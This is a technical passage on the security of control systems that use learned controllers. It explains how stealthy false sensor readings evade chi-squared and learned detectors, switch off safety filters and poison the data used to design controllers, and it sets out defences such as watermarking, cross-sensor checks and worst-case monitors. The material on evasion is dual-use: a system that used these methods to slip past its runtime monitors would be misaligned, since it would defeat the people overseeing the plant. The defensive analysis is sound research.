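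Here τ is the trigger level, and τ₀ is the highest level at which the learned controller should always be allowed to run. For three identical gauges with one reading each, γ is 1. If the total noise is at most 10 mm, the gap between τ and τ₀ must be at least 20 mm. With a trigger level of 1.00 m, the monitor is therefore guaranteed not to interrupt the controller as long as the water is at or below 0.98 m.

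The margin also protects against miscalculating the budget. Al-Eryani fitted a model of the ring network to 400 simulated samples. The error in the state matrix was only about 0.14%, but the calculated budget rose from one to three. The fitted model was slightly asymmetric, so the hidden pattern no longer cancelled out exactly in cells 3 and 6. An exact test counted the tiny remaining effect as a usable signal and gave the highest budget possible for eight channels. When Al-Eryani ignored responses below a margin of 0.001, the budget returned to one. A budget calculated from a fitted model therefore means little unless the engineer also states the smallest response that counts.

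The proof that an attack exists also assumes that the learned controller can push the system into the hidden pattern. The controller could do this in versions of the ring with three or more actuators, but not with one or two. The assumption failed in 5 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani tested. A system can therefore be safe even if it fails the test for sparse observability, though the designer would have to show that the system cannot reach the dangerous states. The tank has no such protection, because its inlet valve can raise the water to any level.

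An attacker with an imperfect model may also fail to keep the pattern hidden. In 400 simulated trials with a 1% model error, the effect on channels outside the attacker's control was large enough to detect 92% of the time. With a 0.5% error, detection fell to 76%. Keeping the model secret can therefore help, but it does not justify a higher budget, because the budget is meant to hold against an attacker who knows the model exactly.

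Finally, the recovery theorem and Al-Eryani's results assume that the attacker keeps to the same channels. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. The assumption is less convincing if an intruder already controls a network that carries many signals and can choose which to alter at each moment. In that case, the designer should count every signal on the network as a channel the attacker controls.

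## Allowing for learned controllers, perception and detectors

The calculations so far have mostly relied on a plant that responds linearly and on residuals with a known spread. Many systems with learned parts have neither. For example, a car that steers by camera may use one neural network to estimate its position in the lane and another as the detector that checks the estimate. Stealthy attacks can still succeed against such systems, and the designer can no longer use some of the formulas that bound the damage.

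### What changes when a network reads the sensors

A perception network reduces a camera image with a million pixels to a few numbers needed for control, such as the distance from the lane centre. An ordinary detector compares only those numbers with the model's predictions, so any image from which the network extracts a plausible position will pass, even if a person would immediately see something wrong with it.

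The network's error also depends on the situation. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, describe the network's output as

y = Cx + v(x)

where Cx is the part of the state that the camera shows and v(x) is the error. In conditions like those in the training images, the error stays below some limit γ. Elsewhere it may be much larger. No standard formula gives an alarm threshold for such an error, so the designer has to estimate γ or set the threshold from recordings of normal operation. If the recordings contain only dry roads, rain may cause a flood of false alarms.

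Nonlinearity makes both attack and defense harder. In the linear power-grid model, an offset of the form Hc stays hidden whatever the state of the grid. In a nonlinear system, an offset hidden at one operating point may be detectable at another, and a damage bound or attack budget calculated at one point may not hold at others.

Early attacks on learned controllers were often easy to notice. Khazraei and colleagues cite one that misled a steering network with black lines painted on the road but was easily caught by an anomaly detector. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on the observations of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They found that existing attacks were effective, but that software or a human observer could detect them. They then trained attacks under a limit on how statistically detectable they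 could be. These were significantly harder for automated methods to detect, and a small study found a similar effect for people. A human operator who sees only the falsified observations may therefore be a poor backup for a detector.

### When perception-based control can be deceived undetected

Khazraei and colleagues asked when an attacker could force a system out of its safe region without any detector noticing, whatever its design. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε at any time. This is guaranteed if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between attacked and normal readings, added up over the whole attack, is at most

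log(1/(1 − ε²))

For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.01. A constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations adds 0.005 per reading, so it would reach the limit after two readings. An attack can stay below the limit indefinitely only if the amount it adds per reading shrinks toward zero.

A system is vulnerable to such attacks when deviations in the plant grow if uncorrected, as they do in a pendulum balanced upright, and the controller settles the system quickly, which is normally desirable. The false readings match those of a slightly disturbed system, and the controller acts to correct the disturbance. A fast controller soon brings the reported state back to normal, which removes the evidence of the attack while the real state continues to drift.

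Suppose the trace in the readings starts at 0.1 standard deviations and the readings are independent. If the trace shrinks by 10% with each reading, no detector's detection rate can ever exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 16 percentage points. If the trace halves each time, the limit is 8 points. A designer can hardly respond by making the controller slower. A less accurate perception network would also make it harder for the attacker to stay hidden, but the system would perform worse when it isn't under attack.

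The attacker in this analysis knows the plant's dynamics completely and can alter both the images and the other sensor readings, but does not need to know the perception network's internals or the noise. If the attacker also knows the plant's current state exactly, the attack can come arbitrarily close to being undetectable. Without that knowledge, the guarantee of staying hidden weakens as the attacker pushes a nonlinear plant further, though this trade-off does not exist for a linear plant.

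The researchers simulated two systems, each with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

| | Inverted pendulum | Car at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | Angle of the rod | Position in the lane |
| Other falsified sensor | Angular velocity | Heading |
| Detector | Chi-squared | Chi-squared and CUSUM, each with 5% false alarms |
| Outcome | Rod driven into the unsafe region | Car driven away from the lane centre, to either side |
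| Signs of the attack | Residuals near normal, but larger when the attacker's estimate of the state was worse | Same average alarm rate as before the attack, over 1,000 runs |

The car is less unstable than the pendulum, but a small heading error still moves it steadily sideways. At 25 m/s, an error of 0.001 radians makes it drift 25 mm a second.

These simulations are better evidence than the theorem meant to explain them. For the pendulum, the theorem requires a quantity to stay below 0.057, but the published constants make it at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066. The attack worked anyway, which is possible because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A designer therefore cannot show that a system is safe by showing that it doesn't meet those conditions.

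The most useful defence is a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. In both simulations, the attacker had to falsify a second sensor so that it agreed with the images. Khazraei and colleagues also point out that an attacker may be unable to produce convincing false images by tampering with the scene, and would then have to get into the camera's software or its connection to the controller. Protecting both would then block this attack, but someone could still mislead the camera in cruder ways.

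### How false readings switch off a safety filter

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter lets the margin shrink only slowly when little of it is left. For the tank, with the edge at 1.05 m, the filter might let the water rise by at most a tenth of the remaining margin in each cycle. At 0.95 m, it would allow a rise of 1 cm. If false readings had lowered the estimated level to 0.75 m, it would allow 3 cm.

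Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, call a filter deactivated when the state estimate makes it accept a command that is unsafe in the true state. Their attacker can change all the readings and knows the current estimate, the alarm threshold, how the estimator uses the readings and how the filter measures the margin. In their simulation, a force pushes an object along a line towards a position limit. Under attack, the object crossed the limit within three seconds, while its estimated position stayed in the safe set and the residual never exceeded the threshold. When they changed the readings by the same amount in random directions, the filter kept working.

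The simulated controller pushed towards the limit at full force throughout. A deactivated filter does no harm while the controller's own commands are safe, so a real attacker might also have to influence the controller. This offers little reassurance for a learned controller, because engineers add the filter when they do not trust the controller's commands.

*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, a follow-up from December 2024, describes an attack that requires much less prior knowledge. The attacker starts out knowing nothing about the plant, the safe set or the estimator, and watches the commands, the readings and the predicted readings for 100 seconds. In a simulation, the attack then drove a pendulum out of its safe range of 0.25 radians either side of upright, while the residuals stayed within the range of normal noise.

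The attacker needs to see the predicted readings, so one precaution is to keep predictions and residuals off any network an intruder might reach. This may not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes work out a controller's internal state from sensor data within minutes, as the heater experiment by Umsonst and Sandberg showed.

### A test for readings that always make the system look safer

In both safety-filter studies, the false readings produced residuals that consistently moved the estimate away from the edge of the safe set, whereas normal residuals point in all directions. Arnström and Teixeira propose a detector that scores this tendency from −1 to 1 and averages the score over a short period. With an averaging period of 0.25 seconds and an alarm level of 0.9, it would have detected the first attack in about 0.2 seconds. It correctly raised no alarm for the random falsifications,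 which had not deactivated the filter.

This attack was the easiest possible case for the test to detect, because its score was always exactly 1. Against an attacker who knows about the test, an alarm level of 0.9 is only guaranteed to reduce the lasting push on the estimate by about 10%. The designer needs a much lower level, and can work it out from the damage the system can tolerate.

For the tank, only readings below the prediction make the water look safer, so the test amounts to adding up the signed residuals. Suppose someone measures the level by hand every hour, and the monitor adds up the residuals between measurements. The filter corrects its estimate by a third of each residual. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches −150 mm, an attacker can lower the estimate by at most 50 mm in the hour, however the falsification is spread out. The chi-squared detector with one false alarm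 a day would allow the attacker to lower the estimate by 1.4 m.

In normal operation, positive and negative residuals mostly cancel. If each residual has a spread of 3 mm, their total after 360 readings has a spread of 3 × √360 = 57 mm, and it would reach −150 mm by chance about once in five days. A flow meter error equivalent to 5 cm of water an hour could also set off the alarm. While the gauge gives false readings, ordinary disturbances go uncorrected and add a typical error of 19 mm after an hour. To allow for that as well as the 50 mm, the designer would have to lower the trigger level by about 10 cm.

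### Hiding an attack from a learned detector

Some detectors learn what normal operation looks like instead of using an engineer's model. A common type uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings from all the sensors and then reconstructs them. Because the network is trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unusual combinations of readings badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

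Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how well attackers could hide from such a detector. They used data from a simulated water network with 43 variables and a real testbed with 82. The data already contained physical attacks, and the researchers altered the readings sent to the detector to conceal those attacks. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack-period readings it flagged.

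| What the attacker could change and knew | Simulated network | Testbed |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replaying old readings | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, not knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One local controller's sensors, replaying old readings | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One local controller's sensors, knowing the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
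| One local controller's sensors, not knowing the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |

In the testbed, an attacker who knew the detector could cut its recall to 0.12 by altering the readings of just 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who did not know the detector could learn from 16 hours of data to imitate normal readings. These imitations also fooled two other kinds of learned detector, so keeping the choice of network secret would not have helped much.

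Replaying only some of the sensors was less reliable. In the simulated network, it often made the attack easier to detect because the replayed readings no longer matched the rest. The attacker usually had to replay at least 40 of the 43 variables, though there were exceptions, such as the replay of one controller's sensors in the table. The detector had thus learned real relations between sensors, which protect against partial replay in the same way that a flow meter protects against a replayed level gauge.

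The team also ran the detector live on the testbed. It caught four of five unconcealed physical manipulations, but none when the researchers altered all the readings to hide them. In all these tests, the false readings went only to the detector and hid harm that had another cause, so the tests do not show how much harm false readings could do by themselves.

### A car pushed out of its lane

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, October 2026) does address that question. It assumes an attacker who has recorded normal traffic on a vehicle's internal network and can overwrite one reading. The attacker has no model of the vehicle, the estimator or the detector, but driving conditions during the attack must match those in the recording.

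In a simulated electric car changing lanes at 20 km/h, the attacker falsified the reading of lateral position. The car strayed up to 2.51 m in a corridor that allowed 0.9 m either side, and it was outside the corridor for 3.37 seconds. The chi-squared detector raised an alarm on 0.7% of readings during the attack, compared with 0.91% normally. The researchers also tested a truck's cruise control on a real-time simulator connected to a real vehicle network. The truck's speed deviated by up to 7.7 km/h while alarms stayed at about their normal rate. With recordings from a real truck, they tested only whether the false readings looked normal, because no vehicle was responding to them.

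The chi-squared result overstates the detector's performance in one way. The car produces 1,000 readings a second, so a false-alarm rate of about 1% means about ten false alarms every second. With Gaussian noise, a threshold that gave one false alarm a day would let through residuals nearly twice as large.

The attack did, however, change the chi-squared statistic. With three sensors, the statistic should average about 3, and it did in normal driving, but during the attack it averaged 2.21. The car was outside its corridor for 3,370 readings, and the average of that many independent readings should stay within about 0.1 of its normal value. A second alarm for suspiciously small residuals would probably have caught this attack, although an attacker who knew about the alarm could adapt.

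The attack evaded two of the five learned detectors almost completely and the other three only partly, although the abstract states that it evaded all five. All five had thresholds set for 1% false alarms. The two that monitored only the falsified channel flagged 0.1% of the attacked readings. The three that compared several channels flagged between 22.7% and 27.9%, because the car's real movement showed up in readings that the attacker had not changed. The researchers count this as missing about three quarters of the attack, but an operator would see flags about 25 times as often as usual. Unless normal flags also come in bursts, an alarm for more than ten flags in a hundred readings would sound quickly and rarely be false.

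Access to the other channels also helped the attacker. When the researchers trained the attack without them, the largest estimation error fell from 2.51 to 0.83. Encrypting readings can therefore limit the damage even if nobody is expected to falsify them, because an attacker needs them to make a false reading elsewhere fit the rest.

### Are learned detectors weaker, or tested less fairly?

Model-based detectors also have low recall against an attacker who adapts, as the acid-dosing trials showed, so low recall in learned detectors does not show that they are worse. Erba and colleagues cite several stealthy attacks that defeated model-based detectors in autonomous vehicles. In the vehicle study, three learned detectors detected the attack and the chi-squared test did not. That comparison unfairly favors the learned detectors, because ud din and colleagues designed their attack to evade tests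 of residual size and did not adapt it to the detectors that compare channels.

A fair comparison would give learned and non-learned detectors the same sensors and apply the damage measure of Urbina and colleagues. Neither study did this. The two studies' results suggest that the number of independent channels a detector compares matters more than whether it was learned.

With a model-based detector and a stable linear plant, a designer can calculate an upper bound on the damage any undetected attacker could do. With a learned detector, the designer usually has to search for damaging attacks in simulation, and the worst one found gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. Learned detectors may be just as good in practice, but it is currently harder to prove that one is good enough.

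### Corrupting the data before the controller exists

Attackers can also target a learned controller before it goes into service. If engineers design the controller from recorded data, an attacker who falsifies that data can make the controller itself dangerous, and needs no later access to the system.

In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied whether a check of the data would reveal this. The check finds the best-fitting model among those the designer considers possible and uses its squared residuals as an anomaly score. The attacker can alter every state measurement and knows the true system, the check and the design method.

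The researchers identified exactly which changes within a broad class leave the score unaffected for any data. The two connected tanks show why such changes exist. If someone swaps the signals of two equally noisy gauges, one on each tank, while engineers are recording, the data still fit a linear model perfectly. But in that model, water drains from the lower tank into the upper one, so a controller designed from that model would respond to the wrong tank.

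In a simulated vehicle suspension with a controller designed from clean data, deviations shrank in the long run to 0.924 times their size at each step. With a controller designed from poisoned data, the factor was 2.674, making the system highly unstable, but the anomaly score was still zero apart from rounding error. An older attack that changed the data by a similar amount reached a factor of only 1.234 and raised the score to 22,100.

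This case favoured the attacker because the system had only four state variables, the data had no noise, and the designer ruled out no models. Even so, the check forced the attacker to make large changes. The older method, which ignores the score, destabilised the system with a change of size 1.46. The new method failed to do so at 8.99 but succeeded at 15.55. Changes that large might be obvious to an engineer who plotted the data.

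Specific knowledge of the plant is a better safeguard than general knowledge. Knowing that water cannot flow uphill would expose the swapped gauges, but knowing that the tanks form a stable system would not, because swapping labels does not affect stability.

Runtime assurance can also help, because the attack ends before the controller goes into service. The monitor then receives true readings and can hand over to the fallback when the poisoned controller misbehaves. That protection disappears if engineers used the same corrupted recording to design the fallback or calculate the trigger set, so both should be based on separate data or on physical measurements of the plant.

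### Choosing a threshold for an attacker who will adapt

Engineers usually set a learned detector's threshold by testing it on known attacks, but an attacker who adapts will use different ones. Among the thresholds with acceptably few false alarms, the designer should instead choose the one at which the worst undetected attack does the least damage. This took one line of arithmetic for the tank's running total, but for a neural network it requires a new search for the worst attack at each threshold, and again whenever engineers retrain the network.

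In the vehicle study, training detectors on labelled examples of an attack did not consistently help them catch it. Of the three detectors that compared channels, two were trained this way and the third only on normal data. One of the two flagged slightly more of the attack's readings than the third did, and the other flagged slightly fewer. The researchers still expect that their method could help train a better detector that compares channels.

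If the plant is close enough to linear for a damage bound to hold, the designer can run a simple residual test beside the learned detector and respond to an alarm from either. An attacker then has to evade both, so the undetected damage cannot exceed the bound for the simple test, however badly the network performs. The learned detector can only reduce the damage further. Both thresholds must be slightly higher than if each detector ran alone, to keep the total number of false alarms the same. For a camera-based system, the bound also requires a limit on the perception error under operating conditions, which engineers have to establish separately.

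## Adding tests and signals that expose false readings

Chi-squared and CUSUM detectors measure how large the residuals are, so an attacker can hide by keeping them small. But the false readings may still form a pattern that noise would not, contradict another sensor, or fail to reflect something the defender has just done. A designer can add tests for these signs, or keep changing the system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

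### Testing the signs and order of residuals

When nothing is wrong, residuals fall above and below zero about equally and in no particular order. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, test both properties separately for each sensor.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks the balance around zero. Suppose five residuals are +2, −1, +5, +3 and −4 mm. The monitor ranks them by size, ignoring the signs, so −1 gets rank 1 and +5 gets rank 5. The positive residuals have ranks 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 10, and the negative ones have ranks 1 and 4, which add up to 5. In a window of ℓ readings, each total should be about

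(ℓ² + ℓ) / 4

For 100 readings this is 2,525. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm sounds if either total is below about 1,955.

The serial independence runs test checks the order of the residuals. A run is an unbroken series of rises or falls. The five residuals fall, rise, and then fall twice, which makes three runs. A hundred random residuals should contain about 66 runs, and the alarm sounds if there are fewer than 58 or more than 73.

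Bonczek and colleagues simulated a ground vehicle whose speed sensor was under attack, with every detector set to a 5% false alarm rate. One attack kept the residuals small but shifted them to one side. The other made them repeat a cycle of three rises and a fall, which produces only about 50 runs in 100 readings. The table shows the share of readings that triggered an alarm.

| | Signed-rank test | Runs test | Size threshold | CUSUM |
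|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Shift to one side | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

They then falsified the heading sensor of a real vehicle travelling at 0.15 m/s, using two attacks. Under both, the vehicle entered an area it was supposed to avoid. The size threshold missed both attacks, but the randomness test matched to each attack raised alarms at a higher rate.

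These tests need no extra equipment and do not disturb the plant, but they take time. The simulated vehicle took five seconds to fill a window of 100 readings, and the tank would take almost 17 minutes. A strong attack can trigger the alarm before the window is full. The tests also assume that successive residuals are independent, so a miscalibrated gauge or a poor model can trigger a false alarm.

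The tests don't have to stay secret, but an attacker who knows them can still do some damage. The signed-rank test uses the order of the residuals' sizes, not the sizes themselves. With a window of 100 readings and a 5% false-alarm rate, up to 37 readings can therefore have residuals at the size threshold, all with the same sign, without raising an alarm. As the window grows, this share falls towards 29%. For the tank, the test would reduce how far an attacker could lower the estimate in an hour from 1.4 m to about 0.5 m. The running total of signed residuals described earlier limits the error to 5 cm because it adds up the sizes. The randomness tests are therefore more useful for detecting unexpected patterns than for limiting the damage.

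### Comparing sensors with one another and with physics

The simplest physical checks reject impossible values, such as an aircraft position that implies a speed the aircraft cannot reach. They catch crude falsifications but not readings that drift slowly from the true value. Checks that compare sensors are harder to evade, because an attacker who changes one reading must also change the others to match.

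Tiwari and colleagues learn such relations from data recorded without attacks. They call the result a safety envelope, a region that contains every state the system reaches in normal operation. This envelope differs from the safe set. A normal-looking combination of false readings can lie inside the envelope while the real system is unsafe.

To build the envelope, Tiwari and colleagues look for weighted combinations of readings that stay close to zero. For a vehicle, one combination is the change in speed minus the average acceleration multiplied by the elapsed time. The algorithm puts the recorded readings in a matrix Y, with one row per moment, and finds the eigenvectors v of YᵀY that have small eigenvalues. Each gives a rule of the form

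l ≤ vᵀy ≤ u

where y is the current set of readings, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the combination in the recording. The algorithm discards combinations that vary widely, because their limits mostly reflect what the vehicle happened to do during the recording. Keeping them caused more false alarms in the experiments.

For the tank, the rule would compare the change in level with the net inflow. Suppose the two normally differ by up to 9 mm per cycle. An attacker who stayed within that limit could create a 30 cm gap in less than six minutes. Tiwari and colleagues also learn relations between readings taken further apart in time, which helps because gauge noise does not accumulate. If the two normally differ by at most 6 cm over an hour, the same gap would take five hours.

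The main drawback is false alarms when conditions change. An envelope learned on a road may not suit the same vehicle on sand or with a heavy load. The system can quickly learn a new envelope, but only when the operator is sure that nobody is attacking the system.

A more accurate model also lets the designer set tighter thresholds, which limit how far an attacker can falsify readings undetected. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) combines a Kalman filter for nonlinear systems with a neural network that predicts the filter's remaining error. The filter uses a linear approximation at each step, so it is least accurate in sharp turns and stop-start driving. On a remote-controlled car and a simulated drone, the combination detected attacks sooner and more accurately than two earlier defences. In one test of the earlier defences, the attack crashed the drone before being detected.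 The method assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the checking software, and ensuring this may require protected hardware.

All these predictions may still start from an estimate that earlier false readings have shifted. Gualandi and Papadopoulos, in *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, avoid this for a while by running a second prediction from the commands alone. They compare it with the ordinary estimate and weaken the robot's commands as the two diverge. The commands are multiplied by

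f(z) = exp(−(z/s)^γ)

where z is a chi-squared score of the difference, and s and γ set how quickly the commands weaken. A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables, so the score stays below 21 in 95% of normal readings. If the designer wants commands to keep at least 90% of their strength in those cases and chooses γ = 2, a score of 100 cuts them to about 9%.

In a simulation of such an arm, this substantially reduced the deviation that an attacker with full knowledge of the system could cause. But a prediction that ignores the sensors slowly drifts, so the method regularly resets it to the ordinary estimate. If an attack is already under way, the reset copies the attacker's error into the second prediction. A reset based on an independent measurement would avoid this.

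### Watermarking the commands

Replayed readings can pass all of these tests if the attacker replays every sensor, because the readings are genuine and consistent with each other. The controller also responds to them much as it did during the recording, so they match the model's predictions too. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as physical watermarking. The defender adds a small secret random signal to each command, predicts its effect and checks whether that effect appears in the readings. Replayed readings contain the effects of old random signals instead of the current ones.

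For a system with one state, the residual during a replay is approximately

r′ + b(φ′ − φ)

Here r′ is the normal residual from the recording, φ′ is the old watermark, φ is the current one, and b is the effect of a command on the reading. Because φ′ and φ are independent, their variances add.

Suppose the defender adds a watermark by randomly varying the tank's inflow with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm a second, or 3 mm per cycle. Without an attack, the variance of the residual is 9 mm². During a replay it rises to at least 27 mm², because the recorded watermark and the current one each add 9 mm². A chi-squared detector with one false alarm a day would then detect the replay in at most about six and a half minutes on average.

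That may be too slow, because water at 0.7 m reaches the overflow level in 80 seconds if the attacker also holds the inlet fully open. A watermark of 1 mm a second would cut the average delay to about 24 seconds, but it would keep changing the inflow by a fifth of its maximum. The designer should choose the watermark's strength by comparing the detection delay with the time an attacker needs to cause harm. If the system has a safety filter, the designer should add the watermark before the filter and give the detector the filter's output command.

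In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), Porter, Joshi and colleagues tested watermarking on a Segway robot following a path. One attack replaced the robot's readings with simulated ones that left the distribution of the residuals unchanged. Three ordinary detectors, including chi-squared and CUSUM, raised alarms on 0–3% of time steps, while a detector that also checked for the watermark raised them on 95–100%. The watermark increased the robot's average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 cm, which the researchers considered acceptable for the task. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 1–5% of time steps, far too many for most operators. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) reports that the method detected replayed readings quickly and repeatably in a detailed car simulation and on a one-tenth-scale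 rover.

Newer designs adjust the watermark during operation. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the detector finds signs of an attack. On a real stepper motor, the detector's confidence that a replay attack was under way reached 100% within five samples.

In their simulations, raising the limit on the watermark's variance from 0.25 to 1 cut the average detection delay by about 94%, although the delay at the lower limit varied widely. The loss in control performance became 2.7 times as large. Raising the limit to 4 did not reduce the delay further but made the loss about 15 times larger again. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) finds that designing the watermark and detector together improves detection without exceeding a chosen limit on performance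 loss.

Cameras make the expected response harder to calculate. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues trained one neural network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how a command would change those numbers. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without touching a moving human arm.

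| Result in 30 episodes | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected only after they began | 0 | 29 |
| False alarms in episodes with no attack | 0 | 6 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds. In the remaining replay, the detector also raised an alarm before the attack began. The column without a watermark is less informative than it looks, because the detector calculates its confidence from how the watermark should change the residuals. According to the published formulas, that confidence cannot change without a watermark.

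The false alarms are the more serious problem. They occurred in six of 30 episodes (20%), and with so few episodes the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%. In a separate test, stopping the robot after an alarm kept it at least 3 cm from the human arm in all 30 episodes. Without the stop, it came closer in 20 of 30. The stop relies on joint sensors that the researchers assume the attacker cannot falsify. They have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

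Disturbances can also obscure the watermark's effect. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) shows that persistent ones, such as a steady wind, make the test less accurate unless the model includes them.

### Which attackers a watermark misses

The watermark has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the commands sent to the actuators can calculate the expected response and add it to the false readings. Anand and colleagues note that a covert attack, in which a fully informed attacker also alters the commands, is provably undetectable.

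An attacker may also keep the real signal and add an offset. If the tank's gauge reads 25 cm too low, its reading still rises and falls with the watermark, so it passes the test. A slowly growing offset also preserves this response, so other residual tests have to catch it. Watermarking is therefore much better at exposing replaced readings than slightly altered ones.

Finally, Al-Eryani points out that watermarking requires the monitor to control a command channel, not just read measurements. A monitor that only observes would need permission to make small changes, as in the bounded probe on a power grid described later. The random noise in Umsonst and Sandberg's heater experiment served a related purpose by hiding the controller's state.

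### Changing the system or encoding its readings

Moving-target defence changes the system itself in ways an attacker cannot predict. In the example with two connected tanks, 5% of the upper tank's water flows down each cycle. Suppose the defender secretly adjusts the connecting valve so that 8% flows down. An attacker who uses the old figure to hide a 10 cm error in the upper level would get the lower level wrong by 3 mm after one cycle and about 16 mm after ten. This error can expose even a covert attack, which depends on an accurate model.

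The drawback is that the plant itself behaves differently under each setting, so engineers must check the fallback and recalculate the trigger level for every one. The defender must also send each new setting to the monitor by a route the attacker cannot read, and change it again before the attacker can learn it from the readings. In the data-driven attack on safety filters described earlier, learning took only 100 seconds.

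Sensor coding disguises the readings without changing the plant. Bonczek and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Miao and colleagues that multiplies the sensor outputs by a secret matrix, and the receiver reverses the multiplication. At the power-grid junction, 60 megawatts flow in and 40 and 20 flow out. Suppose the meters multiply these readings by secret factors of 1.1, 0.9 and 1, and send 66, 36 and 20. An attacker who adds 10 to the first two, as before, changes them to 76 and 46. The receiver decodes these as 69.1 and 51.1, so the outgoing flows exceed the incoming flow by about 2 megawatts. A detector can flag this mismatch if the meters are accurate enough.

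Coding can also expose a replay if the factors have changed since the recording. It adds little protection against a slow drift in a single gauge, because there is no second reading to compare with the decoded value. Like message authentication, it fails if the attacker influences the sensor itself. Authentication detects any change made in transit, so coding makes most sense where authentication would be too slow.

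Aftabi and colleagues describe related schemes that pass sensor outputs through filters with secret, changing settings. They note that such schemes mostly rely on schedules fixed in advance or on known linear models. This makes these methods harder to apply to a learned controller whose plant behaves differently across situations.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

The table covers the attackers described earlier, except those who only eavesdrop or block data, since they falsify nothing.

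| Attacker | Randomness tests | Cross-sensor checks | Watermarking | Changing the system or coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays recorded readings | Usually no | Yes, if a related sensor stays live | Yes, if the watermark is secret and strong enough | Yes, if the settings have changed since the recording |
| Adds a bias to some sensors | Yes, if the residuals stay shifted | Yes, if an honest sensor is related to them | Mostly no | Sometimes |
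| Controls some channels and knows the tests | Only limit the damage | Yes, if enough honest channels remain | Catches replaced readings, not small offsets | Yes, while the settings stay secret |
| Sends commands whose effects cancel out in the readings | No | Only with an extra sensor that registers the effects | No | Changing the system can work, coding cannot |
| Reads and alters all sensors and commands (covert attack) | No | No | No | Changing the system can work until the attacker learns the new settings |
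| Creates real conditions without forging anything | Nothing false to find | Nothing false to find | Nothing false to find | Nothing false to find |
| Alters the plant or its equipment | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, if the plant's response changes | Unreliable, because the attacker may control the changes |

For the tank, cross-sensor checks are the natural place to start because the flow meters already exist, and comparing the gauge with them makes it harder to replay only the gauge's readings undetected. A watermark is worth adding if one intruder could reach both the gauge and the flow meters.

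### States that remain indistinguishable

These methods reduce the range of attacks that can go undetected, but they cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one if both produce identical readings. Randomness tests and cross-sensor checks use only the readings, so they must give the same result in both cases.

A watermark does not help either if the system is linear. Suppose two possible states differ by d. Both receive the same commands, including the watermark, so the effects of those commands cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. After k steps the states differ by Aᵏd and the readings by CAᵏd. Adding a watermark therefore does not expose false readings that already hide this difference.

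Changing the system can help only if the two states then produce different readings. The designer can test this by repeating the sparse-observability check for each planned setting. If every setting fails, the system needs another channel that the attacker cannot falsify. For the tank, a float switch at 1.00 m with its own protected wiring would reveal high water even if the gauge had read 25 cm too low from the start.

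## Keeping the system safe when readings may be false

The monitor has to decide in every cycle whether the learned controller can stay in control, even if an attack may go undetected. It can use the consistent set instead of a single estimate. This set contains every state that could have produced the readings if no more than an assumed number of channels are false. For example, if the tank has two gauges that read 0.80 m and 1.05 m, and one of them may be false, the consistent set contains both levels.

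Some monitors pick one level from the set of possible levels and act on it, which is dangerous if the attacker can influence the choice. More cautious monitors hand over to the fallback whenever the possible levels differ, even if the gauges read 0.60 m and 0.70 m and either level would be harmless. A set-valued monitor acts on the worst level in the set. If the trigger level is 1.00 m, it would hand over when the worst level is 1.05 m but leave the learned controller in charge when the gauges read 0.60 m and 0.70 m.

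### Five monitors under the same attack

Al-Eryani compared these designs in a simulation of the six-cell phone network. The attacker controlled two channels, one more than the network's budget. A deviation of 1 meant a cell was overloaded, and an uncorrected deviation could grow by 48% per step. The readings had no noise.

| Monitor | Left the safe set? | Peak deviation | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|---|
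| Acts on one possible state, which the attacker selects | Yes, at step 16 | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | No | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Hands over at any ambiguity | No | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Acts on the worst possible state | No | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Acts on the worst possible state, but with an outdated estimate | Yes, at step 16 | 18.5 | Step 18 |

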